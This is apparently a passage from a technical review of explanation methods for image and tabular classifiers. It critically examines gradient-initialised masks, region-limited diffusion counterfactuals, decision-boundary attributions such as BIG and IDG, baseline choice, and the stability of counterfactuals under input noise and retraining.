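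Uendes and colleagues call StartGrad provably superior at initialisation, but their proofs establish less. The comparison with a uniform start assumes that the classifier is nearly linear between the original image and the masked one, although a uniform mask replaces about half of every pixel with noise. It also ignores how much each pixel differs from the noise that replaces it. Suppose one pixel has a gradient of 0.10 but already equals its replacement, and a second has a gradient of 0.09 and differs from its replacement by 1. StartGrad keeps the first and deletes the second, which changes the output by 0.09, whereas a uniform start at 0.5 changes it by 0.045. The comparison with an all-ones start relies only on StartGrad's mask halving the area penalty and on probabilities changing by no more than a fixed amount, so a mask that deletes everything would pass the same test.

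The experiments are more informative. They used 500 ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-18 and 300 steps per mask, and scored each mask by

retained class probability ÷ retained image information

where both are shares of the original. A mask that keeps the full probability with 2% of the image scores 50. The table gives StartGrad's median gain over each alternative start. An asterisk marks gains that were significant at the 5% level.

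| Method | Alternative start | 50 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel mask | All ones | 2.09* | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Pixel mask | Uniform | 1.11* | 1.26* | 1.12* |
| WaveletX | All ones | 2.55* | 0.73* | 0.11 |
| WaveletX | Uniform | 2.35* | 3.39* | 5.20* |
| ShearletX | All ones | 52.91* | 135.28* | 236.37* |
| ShearletX | Uniform | 58.65* | 130.71* | 208.74* |

With StartGrad, the average scores after 300 steps were about 66 for pixel masks, 78 for WaveletX and 481 for ShearletX. For pixel and wavelet masks, StartGrad mostly saves time compared with the usual all-ones start. For ShearletX, it also improves the final score. It matched the all-ones start's 300-step average after about 45 steps, or about 33 with VGG-16, another image classifier.

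In the worked example, the score keeps rising as the mask empties. It is 1.9 when the mask keeps half the evidence, 2.7 at 10%, by which point the prediction has flipped, and 13 at 1%. The score rises because the classifier assigns the filler alone a 12% probability of "smiling". The problem should be smaller in ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, because a noise filler usually has a far lower probability for the right class. Still, a high score doesn't guarantee that the classifier would recognise what the mask keeps.

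Insertion and deletion scores, which the researchers computed during the search, moved in the opposite direction. They peaked very early and then got worse for all three methods and all three starts. The researchers attribute the decline to the measure, which needs a ranking of pixels, whereas an optimised mask is close to a yes or no for each pixel. That explanation is reasonable, but the scores would also decline if the later steps were fitting the mask to quirks of the classifier, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

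The time-series tests come closer to measuring correctness, because the researchers generated the data and knew which features determined the label. One dataset switches between three features depending on a hidden state. With preservation masks, all three starts ended with nearly the same precision (0.986 to 0.987). With deletion masks, the all-ones start reached 0.755 after 500 steps, compared with 0.932 for the uniform start and 0.948 for StartGrad. We would expect this from the worked example, since a deletion search from the full input has hardly any signal. But the all-ones start doesn't always get stuck. On the second dataset, it did nearly as well as StartGrad (0.916 against 0.925).

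### Limiting a counterfactual to one region

A mask can also mark where a counterfactual search may change the image. Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* that the explanation is meaningless without this limit. Their example is a photograph of a jay that an earlier method changed until the classifier labelled it a bulbul. The method altered the head, the feathers, the texture of the branch and the copyright caption, so nobody could tell which of these changes affected the label.

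They therefore look for a realistic image x′ that satisfies

class(x′) = t and (1 − R) ⊙ x′ = (1 − R) ⊙ x

where R is 1 inside the chosen region and 0 outside. Restricting the change to the head gives one explanation, and restricting it to the body gives another. If the class flips, something inside the region must have caused it. But the flip doesn't reveal which feature inside the region was responsible, or whether the change was meaningful. It also doesn't show that the region is special, since a change somewhere else might have worked too.

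Their method, RCSB, fills the region with a diffusion model trained to repair damaged images. Unlike an ordinary diffusion model, it starts from the photograph with a damaged patch, so the classifier always receives clean surroundings. The classifier's gradient still needed several corrections. Sobieski and his co-authors computed it on a denoised estimate. Its length fluctuated a lot as the model filled the region, so they stabilized it with Adam, then divided every gradient by the length of the first one. Each correction made the images more realistic when the method turned zebras into sorrel horses.

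The user can draw the region, or the method can derive it from an attribution map. Keeping the top 5% of pixels gave a highly scattered region. RCSB instead divides the image into 16×16-pixel squares, sums the absolute attributions in each, and keeps the highest-scoring squares. In a photograph of a squirrel, this selected the head.

In *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, Luu, Le and colleagues (2025) get the region from Score-CAM, the gradient-free heat map described earlier, by keeping every pixel above a threshold. They map this region to the latent space of Stable Diffusion and set the classifier's gradient to zero outside it. They prove that the trimmed gradient is always less than 90° from the full one, so a small enough step along it still lowers the loss. The proof holds for any region where the gradient isn't zero, so it doesn't show that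 the region is well chosen.

The classifier's prediction flipped for all 100 test images at a threshold of 0.5, and for 95 at 0.7, where the region is smaller. Luu and his co-authors recommend 0.5 but say that users may have to adjust it by hand. Generating one counterfactual takes about 150 seconds.

They avoid a robust helper classifier because viewers might attribute its contribution to the classifier being explained. But their diffusion model also receives a text description of the target class. Given a description of a Persian cat, the model may add longer fur without any help from the classifier, so their method seems to have a similar problem. They limit the effect by running only 5 of 50 denoising steps.

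### MaskDiME

RCSB and Luu and colleagues' method fix the region before the edit begins. Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *MaskDiME*, choose it again at every step. They build on DiME but use the same one-step estimate of the clean image as FastDiME. After adding noise to the photograph, MaskDiME repeats these steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the classification loss on the current clean estimate, and average its absolute values over the colour channels.
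2. Select the pixels with the largest values, 5% of them for smiles and 10% for most other tasks. Widen the selection with a 5-pixel kernel, so that it also covers nearby pixels.
3. Denoise with the classifier's guidance inside this mask. Outside it, use the original photograph with the right amount of noise added.
4. Update the clean estimate inside a smaller mask, built from the top half of the selected pixels (the top quarter for high-resolution faces), and restore the original everywhere else.

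The smaller mask is meant to counteract a fading gradient. When Guo and colleagues used one mask for both updates, the classifier's gradient shrank as the image approached the target class, and the terms that keep the image close to the original dominated. The gradient of a cross-entropy loss shrinks in this way as the target probability rises. Restoring more of the original image in the clean estimate presumably moves the estimate back towards the source class, where the gradient is stronger.

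An ablation on smiling faces shows how much each part contributes. FID measures realism by comparing the distribution of the edited images with that of real ones, and lower scores are better.

| Variant | FID | Attributes changed | Flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask, standard guidance | 95.76 | 6.15 | 55.2 |
| No mask, guidance 8 times stronger | 15.94 | 5.71 | 100.0 |
| Fixed mask | 4.21 | 2.98 | 99.7 |
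| Same moving mask for both updates | 0.71 | 2.66 | 100.0 |
| Full method | 0.71 | 2.78 | 100.0 |

Stronger guidance alone flips every prediction, and the mask limits how much of the image it damages. With the second, smaller mask, the realism and flip rate stayed the same, but a score for how decisively the edit shifts the classifier's output rose from 0.81 to 0.87.

Some of MaskDiME's gain in realism follows automatically from copying most of the original photograph, a bias that Guo and colleagues acknowledge. Its FID is 0.71, against 3.17 for DiME. The gap narrows to 3.29 against 4.89 on a version of FID that reduces the bias by comparing edited images with different originals. MaskDiME is also more than 30 times faster than DiME.

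On ImageNet, it turned zebras into sorrels and vice versa with a flip rate of 99.7%, compared with 94.7% for RCSB, but RCSB's images were more realistic (8.0 against 32.5, where lower is better). Guo and colleagues say the mask may be in the wrong place on datasets with many classes partly because the gradients are noisy and spatially inconsistent.

They also present it as a strength that the edits agree with the classifier's SmoothGrad heat map. But a method that edits only where the gradient is large will agree with a gradient heat map whether or not that map is right.

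### When the gradient selects the wrong region

A simple model illustrates how much noise a gradient-based region can tolerate. Suppose a photograph has 10,000 pixels, and the mouth covers 500 of them. Every pixel's gradient contains random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the mouth pixels also contain a true signal of 1. If we select the 500 pixels with the largest absolute gradients, only about 80 are in the mouth. That is more than the 25 expected by chance, but the other 420 are scattered over the rest of the face.

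Widening the selection, as MaskDiME does, makes this worse. If every selected pixel adds a 5 by 5 pixel square, the scattered ones spread the mask over about two thirds of the photograph, and the edit is hardly confined. Selecting a fixed percentage also always returns a region, even when the gradient is pure noise. The last mask has the most influence on the final image, because MaskDiME restores the original everywhere outside it. By then the image has usually reached the target class and the classifier's gradient has faded.

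Adding up absolute values over squares of 16 by 16 pixels, as RCSB does, works far better in this model. The average is about 0.80 in a background square and 1.17 in a mouth square, with random variation of only about 0.04, so the mouth stands out. But the method fails if the noise is uneven. A patch of hair with no signal but twice the noise averages 1.60, which is higher than the mouth. Because absolute values can't cancel, a square's average depends on how strongly the gradient varies as well as how much the region matters.

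*Simple Localized Counterfactuals for Visual Explanation* used 100 photographs of zebras and sorrels to test several ways of choosing the region to edit. It made the edits in the latent space of an autoencoder. An unchanged image has a similarity score of 1.

| Source of the region | Similarity to the original | Flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No region | 0.74 | 100 |
| Integrated gradients on pixels | 0.79 | 100 |
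| Integrated gradients on the latent code | 0.96 | 98 |
| Latent gradients summed over a first search | 0.95 | 99 |
| Latent gradient from a single step | 0.97 | 98 |

According to *Simple Localized Counterfactuals for Visual Explanation*, the summed latent gradients localised the edit, but the pixel-based region did not. A single step did about as well as the sum, so the benefit seems to come from computing the gradient in latent space rather than from averaging out noise over many steps. This is consistent with how a generator filters the gradient. The paper acknowledges that RCSB's squares might also have made the pixel-based region work.

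The flip rate is nearly the same in every row, so a user can't tell from it whether the region was well chosen. Even a badly chosen region usually has enough pixels for an adversarial change. In the colour photograph from the beginning, 500 pixels have 1,500 values. With a margin of 3 and an average gradient of 0.01 per value, changing each value by 0.2 reaches the boundary. A realistic generator makes this harder, but running the same search in random regions of the same size and shape would be a more direct check. If changes in those regions flip the class as often and are as small, the selected region explains very little.

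Uendes and colleagues tested how misleading gradients affect a mask search, using WaveletX on 250 photographs. When they shuffled the gradient values before ranking them, StartGrad did about as well as a uniform start. When they reversed the ranking, so that the most important coefficients started with the lowest mask values, the search did not recover within its 300 steps. A mask search can correct for a useless gradient but not for a systematically wrong one. A counterfactual search with a fixed region can't correct for either, because it can't move the region.

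## Attributions computed from the nearest boundary

Most gradient attributions use the gradient at the input, which may be far from any point where the prediction changes. Wang and colleagues instead use the gradient at or near the closest such point, because the predicted class depends only on which side of the decision boundary the input lies on.

### The boundary's normal vector

For a linear margin, m(x) = w · x + b, the boundary is flat and w is its normal vector, the direction at right angles to it. Wang and colleagues call this normal the only faithful explanation of a linear classifier. Many other directions also change the score, but they run partly along the boundary, and moving along the boundary never changes the class. The gradient equals w at every input, so for a linear classifier it is always the right explanation. (Fong and Vedaldi regarded the same fact as a defect.)

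The boundary of a ReLU network consists of many flat pieces, each with its own normal. The network follows a single linear formula in the region around an input, so the gradient at that input is normal to the surface where the formula would reach zero. If that surface lies outside the region, a different formula applies there, and the surface may not be part of the boundary.

Take a margin with two features:

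m(x₁, x₂) = 3 + x₁ + 2 ReLU(−x₁ − 1) − 4 ReLU(x₂ − 0.5)

At (0, 0) the margin is 3 and the gradient is (1, 0). Lowering x₁ alone never flips the class because the margin starts to rise again below x₁ = −1, so the flip that the gradient suggests at x₁ = −3 does not occur. The nearest flip is at about (−0.29, 1.18), only 1.21 away, and the gradient there is (1, −4). Raising x₂ accounts for most of this change, but the gradient at the input gives x₂ no weight.

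### How far apart the two gradients can be

Wang and colleagues bound the gap between the gradient g(x) at the input and the gradient n at the nearest boundary point x′. They assume that within some distance of x that includes x′, the gradient differs from g(x) by at most λ times the distance moved. Then

‖n − g(x)‖ ≤ λ ‖x − x′‖

This is just the assumption applied to the point x′, so the bound is useful only if λ is small. In the two-feature example, the gradient changes by 4 at a distance of 0.5 from the input, so λ must be 8. The bound then allows a gap of 9.7, but the actual gap is 4.

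Averaging the gradient over random noise, as SmoothGrad does, should reduce λ. Wang and colleagues state a theorem that the gap then shrinks in proportion to 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, but the theorem covers only a one-layer network of the form ReLU(w · x). The gradient of such a network is always a multiple of w, so the two gradients can differ only in length, while the explanation depends on direction. The printed proof also uses a minimum distance to the boundary where it needs a maximum. In a test of ResNet-50 on 500 images, more noise brought the two averaged gradients closer together, but averaging can also shorten both gradients, which alone would narrow the gap.

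### Robust training and alignment

The gradient at the input and the gradient at the nearest boundary point are much closer in adversarially trained networks. On ImageNet, the average distance between them was 8.48 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.41 for an adversarially trained one. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding distances were 59.9 and 1.23. Wang and colleagues conclude that robust networks have smoother boundaries and gradients that align better with the boundary normals, which would explain why these networks' heat maps look cleaner.

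These distances depend on the gradients' lengths as well as their directions. Dividing every logit by 21 would also reduce 8.48 to about 0.40, without moving the boundary or changing any gradient's direction. Adversarial training tends to shorten gradients. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) shows mathematically that training against small changes to every pixel acts as a penalty on the sum of the gradient's absolute values, which it uses to explain why robust heat maps are sparse. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the average distance to the boundary also rose from 0.55 to 2.62, as one would expect if the gradient had become shorter. The angle between the two gradients would be a better measure of alignment because it doesn't depend on their lengths.

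### Integrated gradients and the boundary versions

Integrated gradients, an attribution method from 2017, compares the input x with a baseline b, often a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line between them and multiplies the result by the difference in each feature:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − b_i) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (b + t(x − b)) dt

Integrated gradients attributions add up to f(x) − f(b), where b is the baseline, a property called completeness. For example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, but integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gives x an attribution of 1, the full change in output.

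The choice of baseline affects the attributions. With a black baseline, a black pixel always gets an attribution of zero because it doesn't differ from the baseline. Wang and colleagues show the effect of a black baseline on a photograph of a black dog and a white dog that a network labelled "Labrador retriever". The white dog's body seemed to support the label, while the black dog received a mixture of positive and negative values. Removing the black dog changed the label to "English foxhound", but removing the white dog didn't change it.

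They propose two attributions based on x′, the closest point with a different label:

- The boundary-based saliency map (BSM) is the gradient of the predicted class's score at x′.
- Boundary-based integrated gradients (BIG) is integrated gradients with x′ as the baseline.

In the dog photograph, BIG gave the most weight to the black dog, in agreement with the removal test.

BIG combines gradients along the path from x′ to the input because a single piece of boundary may not represent the others nearby. The path usually crosses several linear regions, and BIG weights each region's gradient by the length of the path inside it. In the two-feature example, with the margin as the score, BSM gives (1, −4) and BIG gives (0.29, 2.71), which sums to the margin of 3. On the ripple margin from earlier, the slope is about 2.0 at the flip nearest to x = 0.5 but averages 1.00 along the path, so BIG removes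 most of the ripple effect that BSM includes in full.

### One class score or the difference of two

Because the source and target logits are equal on the boundary, its normal is the gradient of the margin, ∇z_s − ∇z_t. Wang and colleagues describe the boundary the same way, but define BSM and BIG with the score of the predicted class alone. That is correct for a classifier with a single output, such as the one in their linear argument, but ImageNet networks have a score for each of 1,000 classes.

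Suppose ∇z_s is (1, 5) and ∇z_t is (0, 5) at the flip. The boundary's normal is their difference, (1, 0), but BSM gives (1, 5), so its largest value belongs to a feature that supports both classes equally, as fur might for two breeds of dog. BIG has the same problem because it explains the rise in one logit rather than in the margin. Applying the bound on the gap to a single class score doesn't help either, because the bound then compares two gradients of that score, and neither has to be normal to the boundary. Using the difference between the two logits throughout would solve these problems.

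### Searching for the nearest flip

Finding the nearest input that the network classifies differently is as hard as proving that the network has no adversarial example within a given distance. This problem is NP-hard for ReLU networks, so all known exact algorithms take impractically long on large networks in the worst case.

Wang and colleagues therefore run three attacks and keep the closest image that flips the prediction. The attacks are projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the gradient but pulls the image back whenever it moves beyond a set distance from the original, a version of PGD that adapts its own step size, and Carlini and Wagner's attack. The distance to a flipped image is only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, and *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) uses attacks to obtain that bound.

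On the ordinary ResNet-50, the search changed the predicted class for only 72.1% of images. For the rest, it returned the last point PGD reached, which the network still put in the original class, so those "boundary" attributions started from points that hadn't crossed the boundary. Combining attacks reduced the average distance only from 0.549 to 0.548 on this network, but on CIFAR-10 it reduced the distance from 0.412 to 0.120.

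*FIMAP* (Chapman-Rounds, Bhatt and colleagues, 2021) uses the smallest flipping change itself as the explanation. The shortest path to a smooth boundary meets it at a right angle, so the change points along the normal. In the two-feature example, the change is about (−0.29, 1.18), a multiple of (1, −4). This also gives a simple check on an approximate search. If the gradient of the margin at x′ points in a clearly different direction from x − x′, x′ is not the nearest flip, unless the boundary has a kink there.

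Paiton and colleagues found that the boundary is nearly as close in many other directions as it is in the nearest one. The boundary normals there may give different features the most weight, so even an exact nearest flip may have no special significance.

### The test on 1,500 photographs

Wang and colleagues compared the methods on 1,500 correctly classified ImageNet photographs with bounding boxes, rectangles that people have drawn around the object. They included only photographs in which the box covered less than 80% of the image. Three of their measures are

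- localisation: the number of positive pixels inside the box, divided by the box's area plus the number of positive pixels outside it
- energy: the share of all positive attribution that falls inside the box
- positive share: within the box, positive attribution as a share of all attribution, ignoring signs in the total.

Each cell gives the result for the ordinary ResNet-50, then for the adversarially trained one. Adversarial gradient integration (AGI) is an earlier method that sums gradients along the winding path of an attack instead of along a straight line.

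| Method | Localisation | Energy | Positive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.47 / 0.60 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| BSM | 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.47 / 0.60 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.34 / 0.34 | 0.55 / 0.62 | 0.50 / 0.51 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.50 / 0.65 | 0.51 / 0.65 |
| AGI | 0.33 / 0.39 | 0.48 / 0.64 | 0.58 / 0.88 |
| BIG | 0.38 / 0.39 | 0.54 / 0.74 | 0.87 / 0.92 |

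BSM scores exactly the same as the plain gradient, even on the ordinary network, where the two gradients differ most, so taking the gradient at the boundary brought no benefit by itself. Wang and colleagues developed BIG because they thought a single boundary may not capture the relevant features, and they say this result confirms their reasoning.

A map of random positive and negative values would do about as well as BSM and the plain gradient on the ordinary network. If the box covers half the image and half the pixels are positive, the random map's localisation is 0.25 / (0.5 + 0.25), or 0.33, and the other two measures are 0.50. A map that is positive everywhere gives no information about where the object is, but its localisation for the same box would be 0.50, well above BIG's 0.38.

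BIG tends to produce positive values wherever they are in the image. On a linear margin, the difference between the input and the nearest flip is a multiple of w, so BIG's attribution is

BIG_i = m(x) w_i² / ‖w‖²

This attribution is never negative, inside or outside the box. It equals the squared gradient times a constant, so a fair comparison would include the squared plain gradient, which needs no search for the boundary.

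Wang and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They write that the reference point might explain some of BIG's and AGI's advantage over integrated gradients in positive share and in a fourth measure, how tightly the attribution clusters. A point on the boundary may filter out noisy features better than a black image does. Energy is less sensitive to the number of positive pixels. SmoothGrad scored slightly better than BIG on energy for the ordinary network, but BIG was clearly ahead for the robust one.

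Within the ordinary network, the closer an image's plain gradient was to its BSM, the better the plain gradient localised the object (correlations of 0.40 for localisation and 0.46 for energy). This modestly supports the idea that alignment matters, although long gradients could increase both this distance and the noise.

Bounding boxes are also an imperfect standard. Wang and colleagues found many that missed relevant objects or were much too large. A more basic problem is that a box marks the object even when the network relies on something else. If a smile classifier relies on the copyright tag in the corner, an accurate map highlights the tag and scores badly against a box around the mouth.

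### A test with other measures

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration*, tested BIG without bounding boxes on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and five networks, using the insertion and deletion scores described earlier. Each cell gives the insertion score (higher is better) followed by the deletion score (lower is better).

| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | ViT-B/16 |
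|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.123 / 0.032 | 0.078 / 0.021 | 0.373 / 0.125 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.112 / 0.023 | 0.069 / 0.016 | 0.346 / 0.051 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.233 / 0.018 | 0.141 / 0.013 | 0.428 / 0.035 |
| AGI | 0.379 / 0.045 | 0.273 / 0.031 | 0.425 / 0.069 |
| BIG | 0.227 / 0.040 | 0.175 / 0.029 | 0.422 / 0.093 |

BIG had a better insertion score than integrated gradients on four of the five networks, but a worse deletion score on all five. SmoothGrad beat BIG on both measures on three networks, including ResNet-50. AGI had a better insertion score than BIG on all five. In Wang and colleagues' test, however, BIG did at least as well as AGI on every measure. Zhu and colleagues give insertion more weight because deleting pixels can produce adversarial images. Although they were promoting their own method, they had no obvious reason to favour SmoothGrad or AGI over BIG.

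Together, the two tests suggest that BIG improves on integrated gradients from a black image in most respects, but they don't show that it is better than SmoothGrad, which needs no boundary search.

### Fitting a linear model around a boundary point

*Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* (Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues, 2020) also computes the boundary's normal, but without gradients. The researchers argue that explanations should ignore class probabilities, because training usually aims at accuracy and the probabilities may be poorly calibrated. Someone refused a mortgage may not care what would have lowered her estimated risk of default from 0.62 to 0.61, but probably does care what would have changed the decision.

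For tabular data, their method has three steps:

1. Take the nearest training examples from the other class, and draw a line from the input to each. Find a boundary point on each line by repeatedly halving the interval in which the class changes, and keep the boundary point closest to the input.
2. Generate random points around it, varying every feature in both directions, and let the classifier label them.
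3. Fit a logistic regression to these labels. Its coefficients estimate the boundary's normal.

The search follows lines to real examples, so it is less likely to end at an adversarial flip than a search that follows the gradient. The fit also averages over a neighbourhood. On the ripple margin, the slope has the wrong sign at two of the five crossings, but if the random points spread well beyond the ripples, nearly all have the right label and the fitted direction is correct.

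For images, the method searches the latent space of a VAE and expresses the result in terms of attributes that the user has annotated, such as whether a mouth is open. Vlassopoulos and colleagues tested this on artificial pictures of flowers, which they had labelled using a rule they wrote themselves, based on petal length, colour and other attributes. The method recovered the rule's coefficients with high accuracy from a nearly perfect classifier. This is better evidence than bounding boxes provide, though the task is much simpler than ImageNet. On CelebA, the method revealed that blur and open mouths improperly affected a classifier's decisions. But it can only find annotated attributes, and the VAE has to reproduce images well enough that the classifier's predictions don't change.

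### Weighting the path where the output changes

Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, keep the black baseline and instead change how much each point on the path counts. In one of their examples, the class score makes most of its rise in the first fifth of the path and then levels off. Ordinary integrated gradients gives the flat part as much weight as the steep part, so noisy gradients from the flat part can dominate. Their method (IDG) multiplies each gradient by the rate at which the output F rises along the path:

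IDG_i(x) = (x_i − b_i) ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂x_i) (dF/dt) dt

It also samples the steep part more densely. In the same example, 31 of the 50 sampling points fell in the first fifth of the path.

On 5,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, IDG had the best score on all 12 tests against integrated gradients, AGI and two other methods. For ResNet-101, it raised the insertion score of integrated gradients from 0.498 to 0.592 and lowered the deletion score from 0.181 to 0.108. A separate test shows how much each part contributes to the insertion score:

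| | Even sampling | Dense sampling of the steep part |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.513 | 0.532 |
| IDG | 0.546 | 0.586 |

The weighting helps more than the sampling, and the two together help more than the sum of their separate gains.

IDG does not keep the completeness of integrated gradients, although Walker and colleagues claim it does. Its attributions add up to the integral of (dF/dt)², so if the output rises steadily from 0 to 2, they add up to 4 instead of 2.

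The choice of output determines whether the steep part of the path is near the decision boundary. Suppose the margin rises steadily from −10 to 10 in a two-class problem. If F is the probability, the part of the path where the margin is between −2 and 2 contributes 76% of the total for integrated gradients and 92% for IDG. If F is the margin, that part contributes 20% for both, because F rises at a constant rate. The paper defines F as lying between 0 and 1 but calls it a logit throughout. Even with probabilities, the path from a black image need not cross the boundary at the point nearest the input.

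### Realistic boundary points as baselines

Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, agree that the baseline should be the closest boundary point, but require it to lie within the data distribution. Their search moves towards random training examples of whichever class currently has the lower probability, and takes smaller steps as the two probabilities approach 50%.

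They also warn that a path from a more distant baseline can cross the boundary again, which mixes gradients from unrelated parts of the boundary. A path from the nearest boundary point avoids this, because any other crossing along it would be closer to the input. They expect attributions from the nearest point to be positive, as the formula for a linear margin predicts, but some can be negative if the gradient changes direction along the path. Their tests used only synthetic two-class data, including simulated brain images in which 53 of 5,290 pixels were informative.

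For medical images, *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) proposes a healthy version of the patient's own scan as the baseline. If this baseline differs from the original only in the diseased area, integrated gradients can't give any weight to the rest, because x_i − b_i is zero there. The paper also proves a limit on how far attributions can deviate, which tightens as the baseline gets closer to this ideal. However, the map will exclude healthy tissue even if the classifier relies on it. An adversarial baseline usually changes almost every pixel a little, so any of those pixels can receive weight.

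Recent comparisons of path methods often omit boundary-based integrated gradients (BIG). *FRInGe* (2026) compares its method with AGI and counterfactual-guided paths, among others, but not with BIG. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses "BIG" for an unrelated method, blur integrated gradients. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the choice of path or baseline determines which features a method highlights and how well it handles saturation. Two methods can therefore give different maps for the same prediction even when both compute gradients correctly.

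## How stable boundary-based explanations are

Suppose two people with nearly the same finances apply for a loan, and the bank's model rejects both. The bank tells one that a slightly higher income would have secured the loan, and the other that she would have needed a much higher income and several other changes. Both counterfactuals may be true of the model, but explanations that differ so much between such similar people are hard to rely on. The same problem arises if the bank retrains its model, or if it can choose which explanation to give.

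### Small changes to the input

Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, consider it unfair when similar people get dissimilar explanations. They add random noise to an input, find a counterfactual for both the original and the noisy version, and define instability as the expected distance between the two counterfactuals.

For a linear classifier whose weight vector w has length 1, the closest counterfactual lies straight along w, on the boundary. If noise δ shifts the input, the counterfactual shifts by

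δ − (w · δ) w

which is the part of the noise that runs parallel to the boundary. For Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each of d features, the expected squared length of this shift is d − 1. Instability therefore grows with the number of features, which Artelt and colleagues call a "curse of dimensionality". They found the same trend with two nonlinear classifiers on artificial data.

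The noise moves the input by an expected squared distance of d, slightly more than it moves the counterfactual, so the counterfactual's movement is less alarming than it sounds. The change an applicant has to make, x′ − x, always points along w, and the noise alters it by an expected squared distance of only 1, however many features there are. For example, if two applicants differ in age, their counterfactuals will too, but this doesn't mean that either applicant's age has to change.

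The counterfactual can jump further when the input has a boundary on more than one side. Suppose the source class covers all inputs between −1 and 1. The closest counterfactual for an input of 0.01 is at 1, and for −0.01 it is at −1, so a shift of 0.02 in the input moves the counterfactual by 2. Artelt and colleagues prove that for any classifier, if the input moves by at most ε and its original counterfactual was at a distance r, the two counterfactuals are at most 2ε + 2r apart. The limit here is 2.02, so the jump is close to the maximum. Showing both counterfactuals removes the instability, since they are nearly equally close to the input.

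Artelt and colleagues compared closest counterfactuals with "plausible" ones, which must also lie where the estimated density of the target class is above a threshold. They used three datasets and three classifiers: softmax regression, a decision tree, and a method that assigns each input to the class of the nearest prototype. The table gives the range of the counterfactuals' median shifts across the three classifiers, measured as the sum of absolute changes. The second column gives the average shift that the noise causes in the input itself, which follows from the number of features (13, 30 and 64).

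| Dataset | Input | Closest counterfactual | Plausible counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 10.4 | 9.25–10.16 | 1.74–2.42 |
| Breast cancer | 23.9 | 23.34–24.05 | 21.42–23.11 |
| Handwritten digits | 51.1 | 53.71–57.66 | 48.78–49.46 |

Artelt and colleagues conclude that plausible counterfactuals are more robust than the closest ones. The difference is large on the wine data but only 4% to 14% on the other two datasets. The closest counterfactuals moved about as far as the inputs did, so most of their apparent instability is probably noise carried over from the input.

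On the wine dataset, the plausible counterfactuals hardly moved even though the inputs moved a lot, so most of the noise must have ended up in the recommended change, which is the difference between the input and its counterfactual. Measuring the stability of that change instead of its end point would probably reverse the ranking on this dataset. A method that returned the same typical member of the target class for every input would get a perfect score for end-point stability, much as a constant heat map has the lowest possible sensitivity.

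### Retraining the model

None of the classifiers in that study was a neural network, the type for which retraining causes the most trouble. In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021) generated counterfactuals for a base network and tested them on retrained versions of it. They trained 100 versions with different random seeds and another 100 that each left out one random training example. They call a counterfactual invalid for a retrained network if that network assigns it a different class than the base network does.

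Across six tabular datasets, retraining the classifier with a different seed invalidated between 30% and 77% of the counterfactuals found by minimising Euclidean distance. Retraining with one training example left out invalidated between 27% and 64%. The worst result was 94% for both kinds of retraining, for counterfactuals that PGD found on a dataset about epileptic seizures.

If retraining only moved the boundary randomly back and forth, a counterfactual just past the boundary should fail about half the time. Higher failure rates may come from the search for the smallest change, which tends to select directions where the base network's boundary is unusually close by chance. Suppose the boundary is about 1 away in each of 100 unrelated directions, with random variation of 0.1 between training runs. The closest of the 100 will be about 0.75 away. In a retrained network, the boundary in that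 direction will again be about 1 away, so the counterfactual will fail about 99% of the time.

### Frozen encoders and changing heads

Many current systems consist of a large pretrained encoder, which turns an input into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a small classifier, or head, that works on the embedding. In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) studied how easily a search can change such systems' predictions. They froze the encoders and trained a linear head on each, using simple shapes, MNIST digits, chest X-rays, film reviews, and film posters paired with plot summaries.

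The search starts at an input's embedding z and moves through embedding space along the gradient of the second-highest class's logit. It stays within a set distance of z and stops when the predicted class changes or after a set number of steps. The distance and step limits are the same for all models on a dataset. The success rate is the share of inputs whose predicted class changes.

For each dataset, the table compares the two encoders that were closest in accuracy (both gaps in percentage points).

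| Dataset | Encoders | Accuracy gap | Success gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | ResNet-50, vision transformer | 1 | 53 |
| Film reviews | BERT, RoBERTa | 0 | 19 |
| MNIST | ResNet-50, vision transformer | 1 | 65 |
| Chest X-rays | ResNet-50, vision transformer | 1 | 27 |
| Posters and plots | CLIP, SigLIP2 | 2 | 15 |

Two MNIST models with nearly the same accuracy differ greatly in how often the search finds a counterfactual. Some of this gap may come from the scale of the embeddings. If we multiplied every embedding by 10 and divided the head's weights by 10, the predictions would stay the same, but the boundary would be ten times as far away and a search with a fixed maximum distance would fail more often. Gemou and colleagues found that rescaling their measure of nearby data made little difference, but this check doesn't adjust the search distance for each encoder's scale.

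Changing only the head avoids this problem, because the embeddings stay the same. The researchers retrained heads from different starting weights on 23 combinations of dataset and encoder. Accuracy varied by at most 3 percentage points in all but one, while success varied by 6 to 59 points. With BERT on film reviews, for example, accuracy was the same to the nearest point but success varied by 33 points.

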